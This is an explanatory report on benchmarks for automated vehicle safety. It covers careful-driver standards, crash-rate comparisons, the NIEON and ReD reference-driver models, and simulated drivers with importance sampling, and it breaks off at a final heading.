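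A high percentile is difficult to define, though it seems a sensible compromise, because few drivers are exceptional at everything. If being in the top tenth for noticing hazards, for braking and for steering were unrelated, only one driver in a thousand would be in the top tenth for all three, and a model that combined them would represent almost nobody. The regulator would have to set the percentile for the outcome, such as the share of attentive drivers who would have avoided a given collision, instead of for each part of the response.

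Crash records cannot identify the best drivers either. At the US rate of injury crashes, someone who drives 20,000 kilometres a year can expect to be in an injury crash about once a century, so most drivers have a clean record in any given decade, some of them through luck. The Department for Transport considered a target based on the safest few per cent of drivers but left it out, partly for lack of data.

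The most demanding standard is the best that any vehicle could physically do. An automated vehicle does not need 1.15 seconds to detect a car, and it seems odd to excuse it for a collision because a human would have been too slow. For this reason, some respondents to the British consultation thought matching a careful human was unambitious. Research by DG Cities, which the Department for Transport cites, found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

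The department's main reply is that a higher standard would delay vehicles that are already safer than the drivers they replace. That argument assumes the vehicles are safer, which the standard is supposed to establish. The department's stronger argument is that nobody has defined the higher standard in a measurable way, and that respondents listed many of the same behaviours for it as for a careful and competent driver.

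Regulators must also decide whether the vehicle has to match the human driver in every conflict or only overall. Suppose an automated vehicle avoids a hundred collisions that a careful driver would have had, but has one that any careful driver would have avoided. It would pass a test of overall risk but fail a ban on preventable collisions, and Regulation 157 contains both. Banning every preventable collision protects people from strange machine failures, but a strict regulator could use the ban to block a vehicle that saves lives.

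An attentive driver of ordinary skill is probably the best minimum standard for each conflict, provided that the modelled driver's response timing depends on urgency. Researchers can check this model against recordings, whereas the 38 near-crashes would include only about four examples from the fastest tenth of drivers. A regulator that wants a higher standard can require a lower overall crash rate.

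### Comparing crash rates

Comparing crashes per mile requires no driver model. It also accounts for how often a vehicle gets into conflicts, which replayed conflicts leave out. Keeping long gaps means a vehicle meets fewer emergencies, while braking needlessly causes some behind it, and both affect its crash rate.

The Department for Transport cites Waymo's results for 56.7 million miles (91 million km) without a human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, the fleet had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists. In a separate study of 25.3 million miles, insurance claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower. These differences are large and come from two kinds of record, so only large errors could account for them. However, both studies cover only Waymo's vehicles in selected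 American cities and use data that Waymo supplied.

Deaths are too rare for a comparison over 56.7 million miles. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. At that rate, a fleet would average 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so having none would prove little. It would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was lower.

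Crash rates also come too late for approval, because a vehicle has no crash rate until it is on the road. Manufacturers can change the software faster than the miles accumulate, so part of the record may belong to an older version. The Department for Transport gives similar reasons for not setting a numerical target. It says that British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term, that the baseline varies between types of road, and that some police forces' records have been unreliable.

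The comparison also uses the average driver rather than a careful one. Suppose that attentive people drive nine tenths of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while drunk or distracted people drive the rest and have six crashes per million miles. The average is then 1.5. An automated vehicle with 1.2 crashes per million miles would crash 20 per cent less often than the average driver, but 20 per cent more often than the attentive drivers it may replace.

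To compare the vehicle directly with attentive drivers, researchers would need those drivers' crash rate. Police reports often note whether a driver in a crash was drunk, and sometimes whether the driver was distracted. But calculating a rate also requires the number of miles people drive while sober and paying attention, which official statistics do not record. Recordings of everyday driving can provide an estimate, but only for the volunteers who agreed to have cameras in their cars.

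## Cognitive models of an attentive driver: NIEON and ReD

Nobody knows how often attentive people crash per mile, but researchers can build a model of an attentive driver and test it in the same conflicts as an automated vehicle. Waymo does this with two models. NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", estimates when a sober driver who is looking at the hazard would respond. Its successor, ReD, also simulates the driver choosing and carrying out a manoeuvre. In both models, the driver responds sooner when the danger develops faster, whereas the UN's model uses a fixed delay.

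### How NIEON times a response

Brake lights ahead surprise a driver on an empty motorway, but not when the car in front is stopping for a red light and the driver may already be slowing down. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, therefore measure response time from the first sign that contradicts what the driver expected.

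For each type of conflict, the Waymo team writes down what a driver would normally expect, such as that the vehicle ahead will keep going. Annotators then mark two moments in a recording. T1 is the first visible evidence against the expectation, and T2 is the point at which the driver can no longer doubt it. The time between them, called the ramp-up time, measures how fast surprise builds:

ramp-up time = T2 − T1

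response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The response time runs from T1 until the car begins to brake or swerve, so it includes the time taken to move the foot and the delay in the brakes. NIEON responds after 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once, and after 1.57 seconds if the danger takes two seconds to become clear.

When a vehicle ahead brakes, T1 is the moment of its first surprising brake light or visible deceleration, whichever comes sooner. T2 is the moment when looming reaches 0.05 radians per second. For a car 1.8 metres wide and a gap closing at 10 metres per second, that happens 19 metres away, 1.9 seconds before impact. Engström and colleagues call the value "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it to balance a good fit against keeping enough events, because looming may never reach the threshold if, for example, the vehicle ahead stops braking early.

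They fitted the formula to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2. They had examined 60 events and left out 14 in which the driver looked away, one with a drowsy driver, four for technical reasons and five in which the driver did not respond. Because they left out those last five, NIEON always responds. If any of those five drivers were watching the road, NIEON is slightly better than real attentive drivers.

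The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time explains about 30 per cent of the variation in response time. Some of the rest probably comes from the annotation, which relies on judgement. As a further check, Engström and colleagues predicted the average response times in the four simulator experiments that Markkula and colleagues had used, with slightly different averages for three of them.

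| Experiment | Ramp-up time | Average response time | NIEON's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 80 km/h, 1.3 s gap | 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| Car, 70 km/h, 1.5 s gap | 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| Truck, 80 km/h, 1.5 s gap | 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| Car, 90 km/h, 2.5 s gap | 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

The predictions accounted for 62 per cent of the variation between the averages, compared with the 73 per cent that Markkula and colleagues achieved with looming alone. Three of the four ramp-up times were longer than any in the SHRP2 sample, so the formula did fairly well outside the range of its data. The largest error was in the last experiment, where participants were looking at a display when the braking began. That experiment is a poor test of NIEON, which models a driver whose eyes are on the road and who should therefore respond faster.

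### Setting the strictness

Waymo uses NIEON as a pass mark in simulated conflicts that another road user started. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes two comparisons with NIEON, one of all collisions and one of those that cause injury. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the 0.63 in the formula, which the paper likens to choosing a faster percentile of drivers.

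Lowering that number only loosely corresponds to choosing a faster percentile of drivers, because it takes the same amount off every response, whereas drivers in the SHRP2 sample differed more when the ramp-up was long. If the fastest tenth of drivers beat the average by half a second in slow conflicts, taking half a second off the formula would match them there, but NIEON would then respond after 0.13 seconds in a sudden conflict, which is faster than any human. Modelling a percentile properly would require a formula for the spread of response times as well as for the average.

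### NIEON in reconstructed fatal crashes

According to Axios' news report *Waymo study* (2021), Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from the previous decade in its operating area near Phoenix, Arizona, and replayed them in simulation with its own system in place of a human driver. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) took the 16 replays in which someone else did something unexpected and the Waymo vehicle had to brake or swerve urgently, excluding cases in which it was hit from behind. They then replaced the Waymo system with NIEON in each replay, adding a model of braking and steering because NIEON's formula covers only response timing.

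| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five of the other six collisions less severe. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's system had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every event, presumably meaning the six that NIEON did not prevent, since a prevented collision has no injury risk to reduce. A difference of two collisions in 16 is too small to show by itself that the system avoids collisions better than an attentive human.

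NIEON also started each conflict with the speed and position of the Waymo vehicle, not those of the person who crashed. This isolates the response, which Scanlon and colleagues wanted to measure. But the 10 prevented collisions therefore resulted from both human reflexes and Waymo's way of approaching the conflict, so they do not show how many of the original drivers would have escaped if they had been paying attention. The test also cannot detect a vehicle that entered a conflict because it was driving too fast, since NIEON starts at the same speed, and it does not count the conflicts that the vehicle avoided entirely.

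The formula comes only from rear-end conflicts, but Scanlon and colleagues applied it to several types of collision. Engström and colleagues think that about thirty scenario types, each with its own rules for T1 and T2, would cover most real events, but they left testing the formula beyond rear-end conflicts to later work.

### How ReD works

NIEON needs people to mark when surprise begins and ends, and it cannot work out what to do next. In 2026, Schumann and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo published a model in *Nature Communications* that marks these points itself and also works out what to do next. Waymo calls it ReD, for Reference Driver. It is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to bring about the situations they expect and prefer. The model repeats the same cycle every 0.2 seconds.

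The simulated driver in ReD works out the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead only from its visual angle and looming, and cannot detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second. If a car 1.72 metres wide is 28 metres ahead, the gap has to be closing at 1 metre per second before the simulated driver can detect it. At 89 metres, the gap has to be closing at 10 metres per second. This threshold is close to the best that people manage in laboratories.

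The model then predicts where the other vehicle may go. It keeps 75 slightly different estimates of that vehicle's position and movement and rolls each one forward with small random changes in acceleration and steering. Physics alone would make the simulated driver far too nervous, because any oncoming car could swerve across at any moment. The model therefore makes predictions that break traffic rules less likely:

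chance of a predicted state ∝ physical likelihood × norm weight

norm weight = the smaller of n₀ and 2 × n₁ × n₂ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₀ is a score for how well the predicted position follows the rules, n₁ is the score one step later and n₂ the score four seconds later. In an earlier version of the paper, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues scored the other vehicle's own lane as 1, the opposite lane as 0.02 and off the road as 0.01. With those scores, an oncoming car that keeps to its lane has a weight of 1. One that is still in its lane but heading across the line has a weight of about 0.04, so the simulated driver hardly considers it.

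Once the car is over the line, n₀ is 0.02, which caps the weight whether the car turns back or stays where it is. The simulated driver therefore no longer relies on the rule. A path that takes the car completely off the road has a lower weight, about 0.013, which leaves some bias towards expecting the car to turn back.

The simulated driver always has a plan for the next six seconds, made up of 30 steps of acceleration and steering. The model gives the plan a higher score if it keeps to the chosen speed, uses the pedals and wheel gently, stays in lane, keeps a safe distance and avoids a collision, or at least makes the impact slower. A plan loses 1,000 points for each step spent crossing a lane marking, and 15,000 for leaving the road. If it leads to a collision at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, it loses 10,000 for that step and every later one. It gains points if it would yield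 useful information, for example by giving the driver a better view. The plan's expected free energy is its total score with the sign reversed, and the model looks for the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

People do not rethink their driving five times a second, so the model usually keeps its plan and only adds a step at the end. Meanwhile it accumulates surprise:

surprise = best possible preference score − expected preference score of the current plan

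new total = old total + λ × surprise

The rate λ is 10^−5.95, or roughly one in 900,000. When the total reaches 1, the simulated driver makes a completely new plan and the total starts again.

Suppose, using simplified numbers, that all 75 predictions lead to a collision at 10 metres per second two seconds from now. The collision penalises the last 20 steps of the plan, so the surprise is about 200,000 points and the total rises by 0.22 per cycle. It reaches 1 after five cycles, or one second. If only half the predictions lead to a collision, the total rises half as fast and takes 1.8 seconds. Uncertainty about the other vehicle therefore delays the response, even when the danger is clearly visible. In reality, the surprise would also grow as the collision came closer.

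To make a new plan, the model tries 100 random plans, keeps the best ten, draws another 100 similar to those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The short search represents the limits of human thinking under pressure. The model also limits how fast the foot can press a pedal and allows 0.2 seconds to move between pedals. Surprise can build up again after a new plan, so the simulated driver may change plans several times, as many people did in the Iowa simulator.

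In one run, the simulated driver was following another car at 54 km/h with a time gap of 1.5 seconds when the lead car braked hard. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, and surprise took another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold. Moving the foot took 0.2 seconds, so the driver's car began to slow after 1.4 seconds.

### Tests in three kinds of conflict

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in rear-end and oncoming conflicts. They then tested it with the same settings on a junction conflict they had not used for tuning.

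The 896 simulations of the rear-end conflict covered different speeds and time gaps. Response times rose with the time gap, as in an earlier meta-analysis of experiments on people, and braking was harder in more urgent situations, as in the recordings that Markkula and colleagues analysed. For time gaps of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, the response time stayed at about one second, and the model crashed only at the shortest gap. No human data exist for gaps that short.

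The simulated driver mostly braked at low speeds and mostly swerved, with or without braking, at high speeds. Schumann and colleagues present this as a prediction because they found no data detailed enough to test it. The pattern is consistent with the physics, but real drivers may behave differently, since most drivers in the rear-end recordings that Sarkar and colleagues reviewed only braked.

In the oncoming conflict, the model escaped towards the centre on the steep path and towards the kerb on the shallow one, as the drivers in Leeds did. On the medium path, it crashed in 82.3 per cent of runs, while 19 of the 22 people crashed. Its median response times were close to theirs. But on the shallow path it typically steered at least half a second later than people did, and on the steep path it relied on steering where many people braked first.

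When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many plans, collisions on the medium path fell from 82.3 to 51.6 per cent. The limited search therefore accounts for over a third of those collisions, and uncertainty about the other car presumably accounts for most of the rest. However, nobody has measured how many plans a person considers in an emergency, and the limit of 100 per round is one of the numbers the team set by hand.

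The junction conflict came from a simulator study by Ziraldo and colleagues in Guelph, Canada. Participants had a green light, and a car from the right turned into their lane on red without giving way. In one version, the car waited at the line and pulled out when the participant was about four seconds away. In the other, it never stopped and was due to cross the line when the participant was about 1.5 seconds from the junction. Schumann and colleagues used only each participant's first conflict, 26 per version, because participants changed their behaviour after that.

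Like the participants, the model avoided most collisions with the car that had stopped and often hit the one that had not. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. This match is the best evidence for ReD, because a model that only reproduced its tuning data would probably have failed here. However, the team manually programmed in the relevant traffic rule for each conflict, in this case that the turning car should give way, because the model has no general set of rules.

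### Removing one mechanism at a time

To find out which parts of the model matter, Schumann and colleagues built seven simpler versions, each with one mechanism removed.

| Mechanism removed | What changed |
|---|---|
| Accumulation of surprise | Responded much too soon everywhere. Avoided every collision with the car that had not stopped at the junction, but usually crashed on the shallow oncoming path |
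| Random variation in predictions | Slightly slower in rear-end conflicts, much faster in the others, where it never crashed |
| Pedal limits | Braked about 0.2 s sooner |
| Looming as the source of perception | Braked sooner than people at long time gaps |
| Looming threshold only | Much the same as removing looming altogether |
| Traffic norms | Crashed less on the medium path and hardly ever at the junction, but more on the shallow path |
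| Value of gaining information | No significant change, except in rear-end response times |

Several of the simpler versions crashed less often than people. The version without random variation treats its prediction of what the other vehicle will do as certain, so it swerves early. Swerving early worked only because the oncoming car never turned back, which is the hindsight problem that Johnson and colleagues identified.

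Without accumulation, the model braked at once on the shallow path and stopped. By the time it could determine which way to go, it could no longer move sideways because it was stationary. Without traffic norms, it was also unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic. In 20 simulations for the earlier version of the paper, this simpler model braked or moved over for oncoming cars that were driving past in their own lane.

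These comparisons show that the model needs most of its parts to behave as people do, but not that people's minds contain the same parts, since a model built differently might fit as well. The value of gaining information, a central element of active inference, made almost no difference. Schumann and colleagues accept that the model could do without it for these conflicts and would then resemble an existing type of engineering controller. The results therefore support gradual accumulation of evidence and trust in traffic rules more than active inference as a theory.

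### Why its response times vary too little

In the oncoming and junction conflicts, the model's response times varied less than people's. Schumann and colleagues think the most likely reason is that every simulation used the same parameters, which ignores differences between participants. This is plausible but unproven, because each person in these comparisons responded to only one surprise.

The shortfall matters most in the tail of the distribution. In an invented example, people's response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, and anyone who takes more than two seconds crashes. About 4.4 per cent of people crash. A model with the same median but half the standard deviation predicts that only 0.03 per cent will crash, less than a hundredth of that rate.

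One proposed remedy is to add random noise to the accumulation of surprise, as in older evidence accumulation models. This adds only one parameter, the size of the noise, but fitting it to the overall spread would assume that none of the spread comes from lasting differences between people.

Another way to widen the spread would be to give each simulated driver a different λ. An experiment could distinguish this from noise without testing anyone twice, by comparing two conflicts in which surprise comes in at steady but different rates. If accumulation takes twice as long on average in one conflict as in the other, noise would make the spread 2.8 times as large, while differences in λ would only double it. Detecting that difference would take well over 60 drivers per conflict, and the existing comparisons had 21 to 26.

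Schumann and colleagues also suggest varying the simulated driver's preferences, such as how strongly it avoids losing speed, leaving its lane or steering hard, to explain why some people brake where the model steers. This may well work, but it would do little to explain differences in response times. When they changed the parameters one at a time, these preferences affected how hard the model braked but hardly affected when it responded. The two parameters that mattered most were λ and the penalty for a collision.

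How fast a driver processes evidence and how much they fear collisions are hard to separate. Doubling either one makes surprise build up about twice as fast when a collision is the main concern, so response times alone cannot show which one makes a driver quick. Researchers could try to estimate a person's other preferences from ordinary driving, then check whether those preferences predict whether that person brakes or swerves in an emergency.

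Neither remedy would cover people who do not react at all. At the junction, about a tenth of the participants who met the car that never stopped collided with it without any noticeable reaction. That is only two or three of 26 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 30 per cent. Schumann and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been distracted, which the model does not represent. To include them, the model would need realistic glances away from the road, and possibly a separate probability of not responding. An earlier active inference model of routine driving already represents glances, so combining the two is a natural next step.

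Leaving these people out is correct for a reference driver, because a pass mark should not excuse a vehicle for failing to look. The narrow spread also matters less for this purpose. But if the same model is used to simulate ordinary traffic, it will produce too few late responses and no cases where a driver fails to respond.

### ReD as a benchmark

Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver" and uses it to assess how well its own vehicles avoid crashes. But Schumann and colleagues tuned the model to the typical behaviour of participants in experiments, who were not selected for being careful or competent. These participants included the Leeds drivers, most of whom crashed on the medium path. ReD is therefore closer to an attentive driver of ordinary skill, which is a reasonable minimum standard but may be lower than the legal phrase suggests.

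The model is partly random, so the same conflict can end differently between runs. On the medium oncoming path the simulated driver escaped in about 18 per cent of runs, so somebody would have to decide what escape rate makes a collision "preventable". Every run simulates the same driver with different random numbers, so the 18 per cent is not the share of careful drivers who would have escaped.

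Waymo has an interest in the result, because a slower reference driver would make its vehicles look better. Four of the paper's seven authors worked for the company, which also funded part of the Delft research, and the paper discloses patent applications that may cover the techniques. Nothing in the published tests suggests that the team made the model slow on purpose. Its response times are close to people's in all three conflicts, and it is given better eyesight than many researchers would assume. The greater concern is that small choices could tilt the comparison without anyone noticing.

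Hand tuning makes that easier. The team set 13 of the 26 main parameters by hand to match human behaviour, and tried only three or four values for most of those 13. In the earlier example, where a collision was certain, halving λ would lengthen the accumulation from 1 second to 1.8. At 50 km/h, the reference driver would then travel another 11 metres before responding, and some collisions now counted as preventable would no longer be. Schumann and colleagues recognise that hand tuning is impractical at scale and recommend a systematic method. For a benchmark, it would also help if someone without a stake in the outcome fitted the parameters and fixed their values before any vehicle was tested.

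The code is published, so others can check the model independently. The licence allows research, teaching and scientific publication but not commercial use, so a rival manufacturer would presumably need permission to use ReD in its own safety case. It is unclear how closely Waymo's internal version matches the published one. Waymo calls ReD "fully automated" and free of hand-coded rules, but in the published model the team has to program the relevant traffic rule for each conflict.

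The published evidence covers far fewer traffic situations than an automated vehicle has to handle. Every test involved one other vehicle, which never reacted to what the simulated driver did, and all the detailed human data came from simulators in Britain and Canada. The model sets no limit on how well the simulated driver perceives movement across its path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and takes no account of darkness or fog. Waymo also says ReD can show how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict, but the paper tests it mainly on conflicts that have already begun.

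ReD still looks more promising as a reference driver than either of the UN models, because its timing depends on how the conflict develops and it can steer. Schumann and colleagues also tried a machine-learned model on the oncoming conflict, but it did not reproduce human behaviour well. Nobody has published a direct comparison of ReD with the UN models, but an independent team could make one using the 38 cut-ins that Olleja and colleagues used.

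## Simulated human drivers around the automated vehicle

Reference drivers such as ReD replace the automated vehicle in a conflict. In simulated traffic, driver models instead control the vehicles around the automated vehicle, so these models have to represent slow and inattentive drivers as well as attentive ones.

### When the automated vehicle brakes hard

Automated vehicles sometimes stop for no good reason. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. In one run, Autoware had a green light to turn left but stopped and blocked the traffic behind it, because it had predicted that a car facing a red light would run it. Whether a stop like that ends in a crash depends on how the driver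 behind reacts.

In an invented example, an automated vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a car 40 metres behind it, a time gap of two seconds. The vehicle brakes to a stop for an obstacle that isn't there. Of every 100 drivers who might be behind it, 97 respond after 1.2 seconds and three, who are looking away, respond after 3 seconds. All then brake at 6 metres per second squared.

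| Automated vehicle brakes at | Driver who responds after 1.2 s | Driver who responds after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | Comes within 8 m | Hits it at 66 km/h |
| 5 m/s² | Comes within 23 m | Hits it at 46 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | Comes within 36 m | Comes within 13 m |

If every simulated driver responds after 1.2 seconds, hard braking never causes a crash, so a developer testing in that simulator has no reason to make the software brake more gently when it is unsure what it has seen. On the road, 3 per cent of the hardest stops would end in a crash. If the vehicle made one such stop every 10,000 miles, always with a car two seconds behind, it would be hit three times per million miles, which is as often as the average driver in Michigan crashes for any reason.

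Some tests do not include a driver behind the automated vehicle. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware in 36 cases in which a car cut in ahead of it. Autoware passed because it never hit the car, but it over-reacted in 81 per cent of the cases. The test specifies only the automated vehicle and the car that cuts in, so over-reacting did not affect whether Autoware passed. Liu and colleagues warn, however, that braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect may cause rear-end crashes.

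### Drivers that follow rules

The simplest simulated drivers follow a formula. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. At every moment it sets the car's acceleration from the car's own speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed Δv:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴ − (s* ÷ s)²]

s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv ÷ (2 × √(a × b))

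Here s* is the simulated driver's desired gap. The other five values describe the driver: preferred speed v₀, preferred time gap T, gap when stationary s₀, maximum acceleration a and comfortable deceleration b. A simulator can vary the drivers by drawing new values of these five for each car, which produces tailgaters with a short T and cautious drivers with a long one.

The formula covers only accelerating and braking, so a simulator needs other rules for changing lanes. According to *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026), these rules usually check for a safe gap, a low speed difference and the effect on other drivers.

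Varying the five values changes a driver's style but never produces a lapse, because the simulated driver sees everything and responds at once. If the driver is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a vehicle that has slowed to 10, the formula with typical values (v₀ = 25, T = 1.5, s₀ = 2, a = 1.5 and b = 2) gives a deceleration of 12.5 metres per second squared, about a third more than a car can manage on dry asphalt. Even a tailgater half a second behind the automated vehicle is safe in this simulation, as long as the tailgater's car can brake as hard as the vehicle ahead.

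A modeller can cap the braking and add a response delay, but the result then depends on the delays chosen. Using a single typical delay for every driver brings back the problem of the average driver.

Other rule-based models give drivers different attitudes to risk. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes models based on prospect theory, which holds that people care more about losses than equal gains and give rare disasters more weight than their probability justifies. Changing the strength of these two effects produces cautious and aggressive drivers. These models are hard to fit to driving data, and they cover single decisions instead of behaviour that unfolds over several seconds.

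### Drivers with limited attention

Cognitive models produce lapses by simulating what the driver perceives. BMW's Stochastic Cognitive Model, or SCM, is a well-known example. As *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* describes it, the model has six modules:

1. Information acquisition covers what the driver takes in from the scene.
2. The mental model calculates and stores the states of the objects that the driver has observed.
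3. The situation manager works out what kind of situation this is.
4. The action manager chooses what to do.
5. Action implementation carries out the choice.
6. Driver characteristics set how this particular driver perceives, thinks and obeys traffic rules.

The simulator gives the SCM the current state of the road and the other vehicles, and the SCM returns the car's next movement. Simulated drivers can respond late because they act on their mental model rather than the true scene. If the automated vehicle brakes while the driver behind is looking elsewhere, that driver's mental model still has it travelling at its old speed, so the car behind carries on until the driver looks back.

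The simulated drivers differ because of chance events such as glances, and because a modeller can give the driver of each car different characteristics. A related model, DReaM, has a similar structure but focuses on junctions in towns.

It is hard to tell how well the SCM reproduces real emergencies. The model is openly available, but Schumann and colleagues point out that its published evaluations cover only a few collision-avoidance cases and mostly compare how speed changed over time. A good match in a few cases shows that the model can respond like a person, but not how many of a thousand simulated drivers would respond late, which determines how often the automated vehicle gets hit. They consider the evaluations of driveBOT, a commercial model from cogniBIT, more thorough, but cogniBIT has published too little about how it works for a proper comparison. Schumann and colleagues have a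 competing model, though their point that evidence is missing is easy to check.

Even with a perfect model of driver behaviour, modellers still have to decide how often simulated drivers look away, for how long, and how many are tired or drunk. Recordings of everyday driving give reasonable figures for glances but much weaker ones for drunk or sleepy drivers.

### Drivers learned from recordings

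Learned models predict what a car will do next without modelling the driver's psychology. A neural network receives the recent movements of the car and its neighbours, often with a map, and learns to make this prediction from recorded traffic. In simulation, the car does what the network predicts, and the process repeats at every step.

If the network predicts only one action, every simulated driver in the same situation behaves identically. *A Learning-based Stochastic Driving Model for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lin Liu, 2021) avoids this with quantile regression, which trains a network to predict several points of a distribution instead of its average. To learn the 95th percentile of acceleration, for example, the training penalises a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The network therefore learns the value that 95 per cent of recorded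 accelerations fall below. A simulator can then draw each car's action from the predicted distribution without assuming its shape. However, a network still can't learn the slowest one in 10,000 responses from recordings that contain only a handful of them.

Emergencies are so rare in ordinary recordings that predicting them well barely lowers a network's training error. If one moment in 100,000 belongs to an emergency and the network's error there is 100 times its usual size, emergencies make up only 0.1 per cent of the total error. A change that cut the error in routine driving by half a per cent would then lower the total even if it made the error in emergencies several times larger.

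The training objective can add to the problem. A network that must predict a single path will predict something close to the most common response. If 97 drivers in 100 brake and three do nothing, it will predict braking every time and be right 97 per cent of the time. Networks that predict several paths with probabilities can represent the other three drivers, but only if the data contain enough drivers like them. The usual tests don't reveal when a network misses these rare responses. Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov, in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, criticise the tests for not accounting for the fact that some prediction errors matter much more than others.

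Schumann and colleagues tested ADAPT, a 2023 neural network trained to forecast vehicle paths, on the oncoming-car conflict of Johnson and colleagues, and it matched human drivers poorly. Schumann and colleagues think this is probably because the learning objectives were too simple and the training data contained too few critical events.

This result shows that good forecasts of everyday traffic are no evidence of realistic emergency responses, but it doesn't show that learned models must fail in emergencies. The test covered one network in one conflict, ADAPT was designed to forecast routine traffic rather than to control a car in an emergency, and larger networks have appeared since. Learned models also run much faster than ReD and cope better with complicated road layouts. Schumann and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with a learned network predicting what other vehicles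 might do and a cognitive model deciding how the simulated driver responds.

### Searching for rare behaviour

Even with realistic drivers, a simulator spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. A vehicle as safe as the average human, with three crashes per million miles, would have to cover more than 30 million simulated miles to have 100 crashes. Developers therefore make dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling.

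Let P(x) be the probability of a particular sequence of events x in natural traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. C(x) is 1 if the sequence ends in a crash and 0 if not. After n simulated runs:

crash rate ≈ (1 ÷ n) × sum of W(x) × C(x) over all runs

W(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x)

The weight W scales each crash down by the same factor by which the simulation raised its probability. In an invented example, one following driver in 10,000 fails to respond when the automated vehicle brakes hard, and only those drivers crash. A thousand runs at this natural rate would probably contain no crash. If the simulation instead makes half of the drivers fail, a thousand runs contain about 500 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash probability is 500 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Random variation would typically shift this estimate by only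 about 3 per cent.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with an adversarial agent, a simulated driver that the program directs towards dangerous actions. The program repeats five steps throughout a drive.

1. For each car near the automated vehicle, list the actions it could take next and how likely each one is in natural traffic.
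2. Estimate the chance that each action leads to a crash, with a model of a human driver standing in for the automated vehicle.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each action and add up the results for each car.
4. Choose the car with the highest total and make its dangerous actions more likely. All the other cars behave naturally.
5. Record the ratio of the natural to the altered probability, and multiply these ratios together to get the weight of the whole drive.

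Multiplying the two numbers in step 3 steers the search towards actions that are both dangerous and reasonably likely. Without this multiplication, the program might mostly simulate cars that swerve across three lanes for no reason, and we would learn little about the automated vehicle.

Step 2 could miss faults that only a machine would have. If the automated vehicle mishandles a harmless-looking manoeuvre that any person would cope with, the human stand-in gives that manoeuvre a low score and the search rarely tries it. Liu and colleagues deal with this by mixing in some natural behaviour, so that every possible manoeuvre keeps some chance of being tried. The formula printed in the paper omits the natural part, presumably by mistake. The search does find unexpected faults. In the 2025 tests, a car that edged into a small roundabout at the wrong moment left Autoware stuck, and its developers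 fixed the fault after hearing about it.

### What reweighting cannot correct

The estimate by Liu and colleagues is unbiased, as they say, but only with respect to their model of traffic. The weights contain P, the assumed probability of the rare behaviour, which the simulation cannot test. If one driver in 2,000 fails to respond on real roads instead of one in 10,000, the true crash rate in the example is five times higher, but the simulated rate will still be one in 10,000. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty of that estimate without correcting the error.

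Small errors can also build up, because the weight of a drive is a product of many ratios. If the model makes a dangerous action 20 per cent too unlikely at each of ten steps in a row, the weight is only about a tenth of what it should be. This is especially likely when modelling inattention. A model that draws attention afresh every tenth of a second needs 20 unlikely draws in a row to produce a two-second glance, which makes such a glance practically impossible. Liu and colleagues avoid this by giving each lapse a duration.

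The right value of P may also differ around automated vehicles. A driver who follows another person usually sees the same hazard as the person ahead, such as a child near the kerb, and can expect the braking. A driver cannot expect it in the same way when an automated vehicle ahead brakes and there is no hazard. In *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues simulated two drivers meeting at a simplified intersection. Priority rules and signals helped the drivers avoid each other, but relying on them could cause collisions when one driver broke the rules or sent a misleading signal. A vehicle that stops at a green light similarly goes against what the driver behind expects. Response times measured behind human drivers will probably be too short for such stops, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

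### Comparing simulated and real crash rates

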